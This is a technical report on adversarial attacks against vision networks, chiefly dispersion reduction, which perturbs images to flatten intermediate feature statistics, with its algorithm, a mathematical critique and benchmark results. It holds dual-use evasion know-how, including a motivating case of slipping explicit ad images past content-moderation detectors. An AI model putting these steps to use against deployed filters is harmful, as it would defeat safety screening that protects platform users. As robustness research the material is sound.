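# Adversarial attacks that target the statistics of a network's internal features

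## Adversarial examples, transfer between networks, and internal features

An adversarial attack on an image-recognition network is a deliberate change to an image, usually too small for a person to notice, that makes the network give a wrong answer. The altered image is called an adversarial example, a term from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues. Researchers make these images mainly to measure how robust a network is, because the same method could work against a content filter or a car's vision system.

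Most attacks target the network's output by looking for the pixel changes that most increase the error of the final answer. A smaller group targets an intermediate layer. The attacker computes a simple statistic of the layer's values, such as their mean or standard deviation, and changes the pixels to raise or lower it. Networks built for different jobs may process images in much the same way in their early layers, so an attack that disrupts those layers in one network might also work on many others. Whether it does, and how these attacks compare with attacks on the output, depends a good deal on which networks one tests.

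### From pixels to class scores

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel, each between 0 and 255. An image classifier passes this list through a stack of layers. In a convolutional network, the type used in most experiments with these attacks, a layer holds a set of small filters, each a grid of weights. The network slides each filter across the image and, at every position, multiplies the numbers under the filter by the weights, adds up the products and, in the usual design, replaces a negative total with zero. The resulting values, called activations, form a new grid, or channel, with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. The channels together make up the layer's feature map, an array of activations indexed by position and channel. The next layer applies its own filters to this feature map.

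The layer conv3.3 is the seventh of 13 convolutional layers in VGG-16, an old classifier that many attack papers still use. For one image, it produces 256 channels on a 56-by-56 grid, about 800,000 activations. Filters in early layers tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, and those in later layers to textures and parts of objects.

The network finally converts its last features, a vector $a$, into one score per class, called a logit. In the simplest case, the logit of class $c$ is a weighted sum, $z_c = w_c \cdot a$. The network predicts the class with the largest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total, so that the probabilities add up to one.

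### Raising the output loss

The usual measure of error is cross-entropy, $J(x, y) = -\log p_y$, where $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label and $p_y$ the probability the network assigns to that label. Suppose a photograph of a cat produces logits of 4 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for fox. The probability of cat is then 0.94 and the loss is 0.07. If small pixel changes shift the logits to 1.5, 2 and 0, the probability of cat drops to 0.35, the loss rises to about 1.1, and the network classifies the image as a dog.

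An output-loss attack searches for such changes under a limit:

$$\max_{x'} \; J(x', y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for every pixel value } i.$$

The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the most that any pixel value may change. Papers on transfer between networks often set it to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a cheap approximate solution, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Backpropagation, the procedure that also serves to train networks, yields the gradient of the loss: for each pixel value, how fast the loss would grow if that value went up a little. FGSM keeps only the sign. Every pixel value with a positive gradient goes up by the full $\varepsilon$, and every one with a negative gradient goes down by $\varepsilon$:

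$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y)).$$

If the loss were a linear function of the pixels, no other change within the budget would raise it more. Goodfellow and colleagues used the same linear approximation to explain why invisible changes can have such large effects. In a weighted sum of 150,528 pixel values where every weight has size 0.01, moving each value by one unit in the direction that raises the sum shifts it by about 1,500. One-unit changes in random directions mostly cancel and typically shift the sum by about 4.

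Real networks are nonlinear, so one large step can overshoot. The iterative version, I-FGSM, takes many small steps of size $\alpha$ and computes a fresh gradient before each. After each step, it clips any value outside the budget to the nearest permitted one. For example, with $\varepsilon = 16$, a pixel that starts at 120 must stay between 104 and 136. Four upward steps of size 4 bring it to 136. A fifth would bring it to 140, so clipping returns it to 136.

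Projected gradient descent (PGD), from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, adds a random starting point within the budget. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) explains that this random start makes clipping necessary, because PGD can leave the permitted range, while I-FGSM with $T$ steps of size $\varepsilon/T$ cannot. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher losses. PGD has since become the standard benchmark for judging defences, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

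### Transfer and the trouble with iteration

All of this requires the gradient, which an attacker seldom has for somebody else's system. The attacker can instead make the altered image on a surrogate model, a network whose gradients they can compute, and then try it on the target model. If the image fools the target too, the attack has transferred.

Szegedy and colleagues had already seen adversarial examples of handwritten digits transfer between networks. They altered digits to fool a network with two hidden layers of 200 units each, and a smaller network with 100 units per layer got 20.3% of them wrong. Random noise of a larger average size caused no errors in the smaller network. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) attribute transfer to different networks learning similar boundaries between classes near a given image.

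The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of altered images that the target misclassifies. Definitions vary slightly, which matters when comparing papers. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) uses a "fooling rate" that counts only images that have already fooled the surrogate. If 800 of 1,000 images fool the surrogate, and 400 of those 800 and 30 of the other 200 fool the target, the fooling rate is 50% and the attack success rate is 43%. Results also depend on whether the test set includes images that the target misclassified before any attack. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) avoids this problem by using 5,000 images that all of its networks classified correctly.

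Their results, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and a budget of 15, show a pattern that runs through this whole literature.

| Attack | Inception-v3 (surrogate) | Inception-v4 | ResNet-152 | Inception-v3 trained to resist attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 64.6% | 23.5% | 21.7% | 8.0% |
| I-FGSM | 99.9% | 14.8% | 8.9% | 3.3% |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9% | 36.6% | 27.5% | 8.9% |
| DIM | 99.9% | 63.9% | 47.9% | 14.3% |

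Iteration makes the attack almost perfect on the surrogate but less effective on other networks. Xie and colleagues call this overfitting, by analogy with a network that memorises its training data. Each small step follows the surrogate's gradient, including bends in the loss that exist in no other network, and after enough steps the image reaches a peak in the loss that only the surrogate has. A single large step is too crude to follow those bends, so it fails on a third of the images even on the surrogate, but it transfers somewhat better. These networks date from the mid-2010s, but *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect. In its benchmark, I-FGSM fooled its surrogate on 99.6% of images but VGG-16 on only 36.5%, while one-step FGSM fooled VGG-16 on 54.6%.

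The other baselines are meant to reduce this overfitting while keeping the output loss. MI-FGSM, from Dong, Liao and colleagues, adds momentum by stepping along a running sum of past gradients, $g_{t+1} = \mu g_t + \nabla_x J / \lVert \nabla_x J \rVert_1$, which steadies the direction and helps the search escape poor local maxima. DIM keeps the momentum and, with a fixed probability at each step (one half in the tests above), randomly resizes the image and pads it with zeros before computing the gradient. TI-DIM also smooths every gradient with a small kernel, which approximates averaging over copies of the image shifted by up to ten pixels, with less computation. Dong, Pang and colleagues designed this smoothing for attacks on defended networks, which rely on different regions of an image from ordinary networks (*Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant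 Attacks*, 2019). Their best attack fooled eight defences 82% of the time on average.

### Targets that do a different job

Attacks can also target object detectors, which draw labelled boxes around the things in a picture, and segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel. In cross-task transfer, an image altered using one type of network, such as a classifier, also disrupts a network of another type.

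Success rates do not suit such outputs, so researchers report the accuracy remaining under attack, and a lower score means a stronger attack. For detectors the score is mean average precision (mAP). Average precision summarises, for one class, how many of the detector's boxes are correct and how many of the real objects they find, as the confidence required to accept a box is lowered. mAP is the mean over classes, so a detector with an average precision of 0.8 for dogs and 0.4 for bicycles has an mAP of 0.6 over the two. For segmentation the score is mean intersection over union (mIoU), which divides the area where the predicted and true regions overlap by the total area they cover, and averages the result over classes. If the network marks 100 pixels as cat, the real cat fills 100 pixels, and 60 pixels belong to both, the score for cat is 60/140, or 0.43. Either score is of little use for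 judging an attack without the network's score on clean images.

The output loss depends on the task, and momentum and resizing do not address this weakness. Cross-entropy over class labels measures how badly a classifier errs, but a detector has a different output and a different loss, and an attacker may not know which loss the target uses. In *Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction*, Lu, Jia and colleagues (2019) object to the baselines above mainly because they depend on a task-specific loss.

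### Aiming at a feature map instead

The alternative keeps the budget, gradient steps and clipping but optimises a different quantity. The attacker chooses a layer $k$ of the surrogate, computes a single number from its feature map $f_k(x')$, and changes the pixels to raise or lower that number. These objectives fall into three families.

The oldest approach pushes the features away from their values on the clean image. Gu and colleagues credit Zhou and colleagues (2018) with first showing that this helps adversarial examples transfer between networks. Zhou and colleagues' attack still included the output loss. *Task-generalizable Adversarial Attack based on Perceptual Metric* (2018) dropped the output loss and the label, and maximised the mean squared difference from the clean features at conv3.3 of VGG-16. This attack has to transform the image slightly before the first step, because the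 difference starts at zero, where its gradient is also zero. Using several layers at once added computation but improved success only a little.

A second family weights features by their importance to the classifier's decision. In *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021) argue that a classifier uses any signal that improves its accuracy, including faint noise that other networks do not use, so an attack that distorts all features equally wastes some of the distortion on features specific to the surrogate. Their method, FIA, blanks out random pixels in many copies of the image and computes how strongly each activation affects the logit of the correct class in each copy. Averaging these values over the copies cancels much of the noise and gives weights $\Delta$ that are concentrated on the object. The attack then minimises the weighted sum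 $\sum \Delta \odot f_k(x')$, which lowers activations that support the correct class and raises those that count against it. FIA needs the label and the logits only to set the weights. Luo and Ge (2025) note in *Disrupting Semantic and Abstract Features for Better Adversarial Transferability* that attacks of this kind have become popular.

The 2021 tests of FIA show that an internal objective does not always beat an output loss. With Inception-v3 as surrogate and Inception-v4 as target, FIA succeeded on 83.5% of images, DIM on 64.6%, the distance attack on 60.3% and MI-FGSM on 41.6%. With VGG-16 as surrogate and Inception-v3 as target, the distance attack did worse than even MI-FGSM, at 73.6% against 80.3%.

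The remaining family, the subject of this report, uses summary statistics of the feature map; the other two are included for comparison. Lu and colleagues' dispersion reduction attack lowers the standard deviation of one feature map, while other attacks raise it or target the mean. An objective based only on such statistics needs no label, logits or record of the clean features. Two attacks fit this family only partly. The Feature Disruptive Attack of Ganeshan and colleagues (2019) uses mean activations to decide which features to suppress and which to boost, so it is partly a crude importance weighting. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) replaces the single statistic with a learned model of how each class's features are distributed.

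A toy feature map with four activations, (0, 0, 4, 4), shows how the families of attack differ. Reversing it to (4, 4, 0, 0) moves it a distance of 8 but leaves the mean and standard deviation both at 2. Flattening it to (2, 2, 2, 2) moves it only 4 but reduces the standard deviation to zero. Between these two changes, an attack on distance would reverse the map, and dispersion reduction would flatten it. An importance-weighted attack with all its weight on the third activation would lower that value regardless of the other three.

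## Dispersion reduction: the objective and the argument for it

Dispersion reduction (DR) grew out of a problem in content moderation. Some advertisers put web addresses into pornographic images, and a platform may screen uploads with both a text reader and a detector of explicit content. To keep such an image online, an attacker has to fool both networks, often without knowing how either one works. Jia, Lu and colleagues at Syracuse University and Baidu X-Lab proposed DR for this situation in May 2019, in *Enhancing Cross-task Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction*, and tested it on four Google Cloud Vision services. Lu and colleagues presented a longer version at the computer vision conference CVPR in June 2020, which added tests on open-source detectors and segmentation networks and a mathematical argument for why the attack should work.

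Both versions start from an analogy with contrast. Lowering a photograph's contrast makes the objects in it harder to make out, and at zero contrast only a uniform grey remains. Lu and colleagues presume that, similarly, if the activations in a network's feature map are all nearly equal, later layers have little to detect and the image becomes "featureless". They call the spread of the activations dispersion, and measure it with the standard deviation because it is simple, though they mention the Gini coefficient as an alternative. If early layers are as similar across networks as they hypothesise, an image that produces low dispersion in one network should produce fairly low dispersion in others.

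### How the attack runs

The attacker needs a surrogate model, for which a public pretrained classifier will do. There is no need to query the target or to train an imitation of it. The attacker picks a layer $k$, usually one in the middle of the network, and solves

$$\min_{x'} \; \text{Std}(f_k(x')) \quad \text{within the perturbation budget } \varepsilon.$$

Starting from the clean image, each iteration has five steps:

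1. Run the current image through the surrogate as far as layer $k$, which gives a feature map.
2. Compute the standard deviation of all the activations in the map, pooling every position and every channel.
3. Backpropagate from this number to the pixels to get its gradient.
4. Move the pixel values in the direction that lowers it.
5. Clip any pixel value that has left the budget.

DR uses no labels, so an attacker can use photographs of things for which the surrogate has no class. It also does not need the layers after $k$, so each iteration takes less computation than a full pass through the surrogate. Unlike the distance attack on conv3.3, DR does not need to alter the image before the first step, because the feature map of an ordinary photograph already has some dispersion to reduce.

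The CVPR paper does not make clear how the attack uses the gradient to update the image. Its printed algorithm subtracts the raw gradient, with no step size or sign function, yet Lu and colleagues report a step size of 4 and 100 steps for their tests on open-source networks. Those settings fit signed steps like those of I-FGSM. For the cloud services they used Adam, a standard optimiser that divides a running average of each pixel's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, so that pixels with small gradients also change. The algorithm in Jia and colleagues' version already used Adam.

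Dispersion reduction is much weaker when it evens out only the highest 20% of the activations, as Lu and colleagues found in their supplement. With VGG-16 as surrogate, this version lowered the mAP of the detector Faster R-CNN only to 18.1, against 2.9 for the full attack. A possible explanation, following the contrast analogy, is that the strongest activations can become equal to one another while all staying far above the rest. Restricting the attack to a box half the height and half the width of the map, placed over the strongest activations, weakened it much less. The detector's mAP fell to 3.2, although they altered only the matching part of the image, about a quarter of it.

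### The gradient on four activations

For $n$ activations $a_1, \dots, a_n$ with mean $\bar a$, the sample standard deviation and its derivative are

$$\text{Std}(a) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2}, \qquad \frac{\partial\, \text{Std}(a)}{\partial a_i} = \frac{a_i - \bar a}{(n-1)\,\text{Std}(a)}.$$

The derivative is positive for activations above the mean and negative for those below it, and its size is proportional to the distance from the mean. For example, a toy feature map with activations (4, 1, 1, 0) has a mean of 1.5 and deviations of (2.5, -0.5, -0.5, -1.5). The squared deviations add up to 9, so the standard deviation is $\sqrt{9/3}$, or about 1.73. Dividing each deviation by 3 × 1.73 gives a gradient of about (0.48, -0.10, -0.10, -0.29).

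Subtracting this gradient once gives (3.52, 1.10, 1.10, 0.29). The mean is still 1.5, but every activation is 19% closer to it, and the standard deviation has dropped to 1.40. More steps in the same direction would keep shrinking these distances evenly until all four activations equalled 1.5. Jia and colleagues note that the objective reaches its optimum when all the activations in the map are equal.

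An attacker can only change pixels, and each pixel affects many activations. Suppose that raising one pixel value by one unit raises the first activation by 0.1 and the second by 0.2. The standard deviation would then change by 0.1 × 0.48 − 0.2 × 0.10, or about +0.03, so a signed step lowers that pixel. This brings the first activation towards the mean but pushes the second away from it. The standard deviation still falls because the first effect is larger.

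The derivatives are tiny in a real feature map. At conv3.3 of VGG-16, the derivative with respect to an activation one standard deviation above the mean is about one over the number of activations, or 1/800,000. Raw gradient steps would probably barely change the pixels, which is another reason to think that the experiments used signed steps or Adam throughout.

The CVPR paper's equation for this derivative has the factor $2/(\sqrt{n-1}\,\text{Std}(a))$ instead of the correct $1/((n-1)\,\text{Std}(a))$, which makes the result $2\sqrt{n-1}$ times too large. For the toy map, the printed formula gives (1.67, -0.33, -0.33, -1.00), about 3.5 times the true gradient. The 2019 version has the correct factor. The error is harmless because a positive constant doesn't change the direction of the step, and the equation multiplies the whole expression by a free step size.

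### The argument from covariance

To explain why lower dispersion should cause errors, Lu and colleagues adapt the linear argument that Goodfellow and colleagues used for FGSM. They treat everything after the attacked layer as a single weighted sum per class and leave out the biases, the constants added to such sums. The logit of the correct class is then $y_c = w_c \cdot a$. If the network classifies the image correctly, this logit is the largest, and Lu and colleagues infer that $w_c$ and $a$ must be "highly aligned", with the class's large weights falling on large activations.

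Now let the attack move the activations a distance $\alpha$ along the negative gradient. With the constant corrected, the logit changes by

$$\Delta y_c = -\alpha \, \frac{\text{Cov}(w_c, a)}{\text{Std}(a)}, \qquad \text{Cov}(w_c, a) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_i (w_{c,i} - \bar w_c)(a_i - \bar a).$$

When the correct class's above-average weights tend to coincide with above-average activations, the covariance is positive and every step lowers that class's logit. For example, a class with weights (1, 0, 0, 0) has a logit of 4 on the toy map and a covariance of 0.83. Dividing the covariance by 1.73 gives a drop of 0.48 for a step with $\alpha = 1$, which matches the first activation's fall from 4 to 3.52.

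Lu and colleagues add that $\alpha$ is roughly the size of the pixel change multiplied by the sensitivity of the features to the pixels. This sensitivity is often high, so the drop could be large. They also argue that $y_c$ can be any activation that is large when the network has detected something useful, such as a class logit or the score of a box in an object detector, so they call the attack task-agnostic.

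The argument does explain why the attack needs no label, because the same feature change would lower the logit of whichever class lined up with the features. However, the step from a large logit to a positive covariance is not valid in general. This is a matter of algebra rather than a finding of the paper, which reports no covariances measured in a real network. Any logit without a bias splits into two parts:

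$$w_c \cdot a = (n-1)\,\text{Cov}(w_c, a) + n\,\bar w_c\,\bar a.$$

Shrinking the activations evenly toward their mean reduces the covariance part of a logit and leaves the product of the averages unchanged. A logit can be large entirely because of the averages, especially after a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and so gives the activations a positive mean unless they are all zero. For example, if the correct class has weights (1, 2, 2, 2) and its only rival has weights (1, 0, 0, 0), their logits on the toy map are 8 and 4, but the covariance between the correct class's weights and the activations is −0.83. As dispersion falls to zero, the correct class's logit rises to 10.5 and the rival's falls to 1.5, so the attack makes the network more confident in the correct class.

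### When a smaller spread changes the label

Even where the covariance is positive, a falling logit does not necessarily cause an error. The label depends on the difference between the correct class's logit and the highest other logit, and both can fall or move closer together without changing order. Lu and colleagues do not calculate when the order changes, but the calculation is short because the feature change in their argument shrinks every deviation from the mean by the same factor. Let $t$ be the fraction of the deviation that remains, from 1 for the clean map to 0 for a completely flat one. The activations are then $\bar a + t(a_i - \bar a)$, and every logit changes linearly with $t$ between its clean value and its value on the flat map.

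Take two classes, the correct one with weights (1, 0, 0, 0) and a rival with weights (0, 0, 0, 1).

| Deviation remaining | Activations | Correct class | Rival, no bias | Rival, bias of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | (4, 1, 1, 0) | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 50% | (2.75, 1.25, 1.25, 0.75) | 2.75 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| 25% | (2.125, 1.375, 1.375, 1.125) | 2.125 | 1.125 | 2.125 |
| 10% | (1.75, 1.45, 1.45, 1.35) | 1.75 | 1.35 | 2.35 |
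| 0% | (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Without biases, reducing the dispersion lowers the correct class's logit from 4 to 1.5, as the covariance argument predicts, but the label never changes because the two classes tie only at zero dispersion. If the other class has a bias of 1, the two logits are equal when a quarter of the deviation remains, and any further shrinkage flips the label. The bias stays fixed as the features flatten, so its relative effect grows.

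A difference in total weight can have the same effect as a difference in bias. The two classes in this example have the same total weight, but a third class with weights (0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4) and no bias would have a logit of 2.4 at every level of dispersion, which exceeds the correct class's logit once 64% of the deviation is gone. In general, the network assigns a nearly flat map to the class whose bias plus total weight times the mean activation is largest. An attacker who minimises dispersion evenly pushes every image towards that class, so images that already belong to it are safe from this attack.

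An object detector can fail at a smaller reduction in dispersion than a classifier. In the example without biases, the softmax probability of the correct class drops from 0.98 on the clean map to 0.73 when a quarter of the deviation remains and to 0.60 when a tenth remains. A classifier is still correct at 0.60, but a detector that only reports boxes with confidence above, say, 0.7 would drop the object. Lu and colleagues observe objects vanishing from the output of detectors and segmentation networks under DR, although this calculation cannot show that reduced confidence is the reason.

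An experiment on images rather than features tests the contrast analogy and confirms that the effect of lower contrast depends heavily on biases. In *Scalar Invariant Networks with Zero Bias*, Geng, Ye and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers with and without biases, then multiplied the pixel values of the test images by constants below one. An ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 75.4% accuracy to 66.7% at a quarter of the original contrast and to 21.8% at a twentieth. The version without biases stayed at 73.8% even at a ten-thousandth. Geng and colleagues prove that scaling the image cannot change this network's predictions, because without biases, convolution, pooling and ReLU all scale their output by the same positive factor as their input. Every logit therefore shrinks by the same factor, and the logits keep their order.

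A network can recognize an image with a ten-thousandth of the usual contrast, which a person cannot make out, as long as nothing inside the network acts as a threshold. Biases act as thresholds, and Geng and colleagues compare them to the level of input that a biological neuron needs before it fires. Low contrast therefore does not necessarily mean little information. Unless the dispersion is exactly zero, anyone who knows the mean and $t$ can stretch an evenly shrunken feature map back to the original. The experiment multiplies pixels by a constant, which moves them towards zero, while DR moves activations towards their mean. This is the same as multiplying the activations by a common factor and then adding a common shift. The proof does not cover the shift, so differences in total weight can still cause errors in a network without biases.

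Real networks also have many layers after the attacked one, each with its own thresholds. Suppose a filter in the next layer has weights (1, −1, 0, 0), a bias of −1 and a ReLU, so that it responds to the contrast between the first two activations. On the clean toy map its output is 4 − 1 − 1 = 2. If the attack shrinks every deviation to a fraction $t$ of its original size, the output becomes $3t - 1$ until it reaches zero at $t = 1/3$. Below that, the ReLU keeps the output at zero, and the filter passes no trace of the pattern to later layers. A filter with a positive bias would instead stay active on a flat map. Many such changes together could alter the features well beyond a loss of contrast. Lu and colleagues report that minimising dispersion at conv3.3 of VGG-16 also distorts the features at conv5.3, six convolutional layers later.

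The other likely source of errors is that a real attack shrinks the features unevenly. The objective measures only the total spread, and many different feature maps have the same spread. Shrinking the toy map evenly to a third of its dispersion gives about (2.33, 1.33, 1.33, 1.00), and the correct class still wins. The map (1, 2, 1, 2) has the same mean and the same standard deviation of 0.58, but the rival wins by 2 to 1, without any bias. An attack that reached this second map would have scrambled the features as well as flattened them.

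The perturbation budget makes some unevenness almost inevitable. With a budget of 16, an attacker can smooth out a faint texture whose pixel values vary by ten in either direction, but can only weaken a sharp edge between pixel values of 50 and 250 to one between 66 and 234. The attacker can also add patterns that partly cancel a filter's response, but these set off other filters, as in the single-pixel example above. It is hard to say how much of DR's effect comes from flattening and how much from this scrambling. To separate the two, an experiment would have to replace the clean features inside the network with an evenly shrunken copy and compare the resulting errors with those from a real attack at the same dispersion.

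Results from a related attack suggest that flattening may not be essential. In *Corrupting Attention*, Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) targeted the attention scores of detection transformers, which determine how strongly each image region draws on every other. Pushing all the scores for an object towards the same value cut a detector's mAP from 42.1 to below 3, but so did reversing their order or shuffling them, neither of which flattens the scores. They computed the gradients on the detector itself, so the comparison provides little evidence about transfer. The results also may not apply to feature maps, since the attack targeted only attention scores.

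### Batch normalisation and layer normalisation

Most networks since the mid-2010s contain normalisation layers, which recentre and rescale activations. DR works by changing the scale of the features, so its effect depends heavily on where a normalisation layer gets its statistics. Lu and colleagues do not discuss this, but how normalisation affects a uniform shrinkage of the features follows from the definitions.

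Batch normalisation, which Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) introduced in *Batch Normalization*, is the usual choice in convolutional networks such as ResNet-152, one of the surrogates for DR. During training, it subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation that it computes for each channel over a small batch of images. After training, it uses fixed values estimated from the training data:

$$\text{BN}(a_i) = \gamma\,\frac{a_i - \mu_{\text{train}}}{\sigma_{\text{train}}} + \beta,$$

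where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned constants. As Ioffe and Szegedy point out, the layer is then simply a linear transform. An attacked image has no influence on $\mu_{\text{train}}$ or $\sigma_{\text{train}}$, so if the attack has cut the differences between activations in a channel to a quarter, they are still a quarter of their usual size after the layer.

*Layer Normalization* (Ba, Kiros and Hinton, 2016) introduced layer normalisation, which computes the mean and standard deviation from the current input alone, both during training and afterwards. Vision transformers generally use it, applying it separately at each image position. If every activation's distance from a common mean shrinks by the same factor, so does the standard deviation, and dividing by the standard deviation restores the original pattern.

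We can illustrate the difference with the toy map by treating its four activations as one channel for batch normalisation and as one position for layer normalisation. Both methods usually compute the standard deviation by dividing by $n$ rather than $n-1$, so the clean value is 1.5 instead of 1.73. We assume that the training mean and standard deviation are both 1.5 as well, and leave out the learned constants.

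| Input | After batch normalisation | After layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Clean: (4, 1, 1, 0) | (1.67, −0.33, −0.33, −1.00) | (1.67, −0.33, −0.33, −1.00) |
| Shrunk to a quarter: (2.125, 1.375, 1.375, 1.125) | (0.42, −0.08, −0.08, −0.25) | (1.67, −0.33, −0.33, −1.00) |

Ioffe and Szegedy considered using statistics from a single image but rejected the idea because it changes what a network can represent by "discarding the absolute scale of activations". An attack on dispersion exploits the information they wanted to preserve. Batch normalisation also brings back the problem of biases. Its fixed mean and learned $\beta$ both add constants that do not shrink with the features, so a network with batch normalisation has thresholds even if its convolutions have no biases.

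Layer normalisation cancels an even shrinkage completely only if it acts directly on the attacked features. Ba and colleagues originally placed it after a layer's weights, and they show that such a network is unaffected by rescaling a single input but responds to a constant added to every input value. Each filter multiplies the constant by the sum of its weights, so the shift differs between outputs. A convolution between the attacked layer and the normalisation also makes the shift uneven. Many vision transformers avoid this by normalising the features before applying the weights, which removes both the common factor and the common shift.

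The cancellation also fails very close to zero dispersion. Saied and Fleuret (2026), in *Normalization Equivariance for Arbitrary Backbones, with Application to Image Denoising*, use the same kind of normalisation to make image-denoising networks insensitive to changes in brightness and contrast. They add 0.00001 to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. The addition hardly matters for the toy map at a quarter of its dispersion, where the standard deviation is 0.375, but if the dispersion fell to around 0.00001, the normalised features would be only about half their usual size. A perfectly flat input gives all zeros, and no normalisation can recover the lost pattern. An attack on a photograph with a budget of 16 seems unlikely to reduce the dispersion that far.

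To save computation, some newer networks normalise activations by dividing them by their root mean square without first subtracting the mean. This cancels a common factor but not a common shift, so it only partly undoes the shrinkage. The clean toy map becomes (1.89, 0.47, 0.47, 0), and the map at a quarter of its dispersion becomes (1.37, 0.89, 0.89, 0.73).

The most important exception in practice is probably the skip connection, a path that carries a layer's input around a block of computation and adds it to the block's output. Geng and colleagues show that skip connections do no harm in a network without biases or normalisation, because the input and the block's output shrink by the same factor. In a transformer, layer normalisation is usually applied at the start of the block but not on the skip path. Shrinking the features evenly then leaves the block's output at full size, while the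 features on the skip path have less contrast than usual when the two are added.

Suppose a block adds (0, 0, 0, 2) to the toy map. On the clean image the sum is (4, 1, 1, 2), and the correct class, with weights (1, 0, 0, 0), beats the rival by 4 to 2. If the attack leaves a quarter of the deviation on the skip path and the block still adds (0, 0, 0, 2), the sum is (2.125, 1.375, 1.375, 3.125) and the rival wins, even though neither class has a bias. The label flips once half of the deviation is gone. Normalising the sum afterwards does not change this, because it preserves the order of the values.

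## Dispersion reduction tested on detectors, segmentation models and a cloud service

In 2019 and 2020, Lu and colleagues tested DR on five object detectors (YOLOv3, RetinaNet, SSD, Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN) and two segmentation networks (DeepLabv3 and FCN), all public and now old. They made the altered images on three surrogate classifiers, VGG-16, Inception-v3 and ResNet-152, with a budget of 16. The photographs came from COCO and PASCAL VOC, two collections of everyday scenes with labelled objects, 1,000 from each. Testing every network with each surrogate and collection gave 30 cases for detection and 12 for segmentation.

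Lu and colleagues compared DR with PGD, MI-FGSM, DIM and TI-DIM, running each of these four attacks twice, once with 20 small steps, as in earlier papers, and once with DR's setting of 100 steps of size 4. DR left the lowest mAP in 25 of the 30 detection cases, and the five exceptions were all on YOLOv3. For segmentation, they count 11 wins out of 12, but their published scores show only 10. DR lost the other two narrowly, both on DeepLabv3 with VOC images. MI-FGSM from VGG-16 left an mIoU of 21.6 against DR's 21.8, and TI-DIM from ResNet-152 left 26.6 against 27.0.

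A further test used 5,000 ImageNet photographs, and DR did best in 17 of 21 cases. Many ImageNet photographs have no labelled boxes or regions, so Lu and colleagues scored each network against its own output on the clean image, which makes the clean score 100. The COCO and VOC tables include no clean scores, so it is hard to tell how much damage a given mAP represents.

### Similar backbones and the exception of YOLOv3

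Detectors and segmentation networks usually contain a backbone, a classifier without its final layers that turns the image into features for the rest of the network. If DR works by disrupting features that networks share, it should work best when the target's backbone resembles the surrogate. The table gives the average mAP on COCO and VOC after DR attacks from each surrogate, then the averages over all three surrogates for DR and for TI-DIM at 100 steps.

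| Target | Backbone | DR from VGG-16 | DR from Inception-v3 | DR from ResNet-152 | DR, all three | TI-DIM, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | DarkNet-53 | 29.0 | 34.7 | 33.3 | 32.3 | 30.2 |
| RetinaNet | ResNet-50 | 7.0 | 13.7 | 9.6 | 10.1 | 12.7 |
| SSD | MobileNet | 6.1 | 14.3 | 6.2 | 8.8 | 14.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 2.7 | 11.3 | 2.6 | 5.5 | 7.6 |
| Mask R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 4.2 | 13.4 | 3.8 | 7.1 | 9.0 |

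The backbones' similarity to the surrogates does not seem to explain the results. Three of the detectors use ResNet-50, a smaller relative of ResNet-152, while YOLOv3 uses DarkNet-53, which belongs to a different family from all three surrogates. DR had its largest advantage over TI-DIM on SSD, whose MobileNet backbone is no closer to the surrogates than DarkNet-53.

ResNet-152 also had no special advantage as a surrogate against other ResNets. On the three detectors that use ResNet-50, its attacks left an average mAP of 5.3, compared with 4.6 for VGG-16. That is about 15% higher, which means a weaker attack, and the gap was also about 15% on YOLOv3, which is not built on a ResNet. VGG-16 was also the better surrogate against the two segmentation networks, which use ResNet-101, leaving an average mIoU of 16.6 compared with 20.9 for ResNet-152. Similarity between surrogate and target seems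 to have mattered less than something about VGG-16 that makes it a good surrogate in general.

None of these surrogates had exactly the same backbone as a target, and later studies suggest that an exact match makes a large difference. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD with a budget of 16 on 11 detectors and segmentation networks for driving scenes. Images made on a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone had these effects on other networks:

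| Target | Backbone | Clean mAP | mAP under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN (segmentation) | ResNet-50 | 19.8 | 1.5 |
| Faster R-CNN (detection) | ResNet-101 | 30.3 | 7.5 |
| Faster R-CNN (detection) | Swin-T, a transformer | 31.8 | 17.0 |

The attack did far more damage to a network with the same backbone and a different task than to one with the same task and a different backbone. Chen and colleagues used the detector's own loss, and the images still ruined the segmentation. This weakens part of the case for DR, namely Lu and colleagues' argument that output-loss attacks transfer poorly between tasks because their losses are specific to one task. However, all 11 networks had been trained on the same driving dataset, which gave the attack an advantage.

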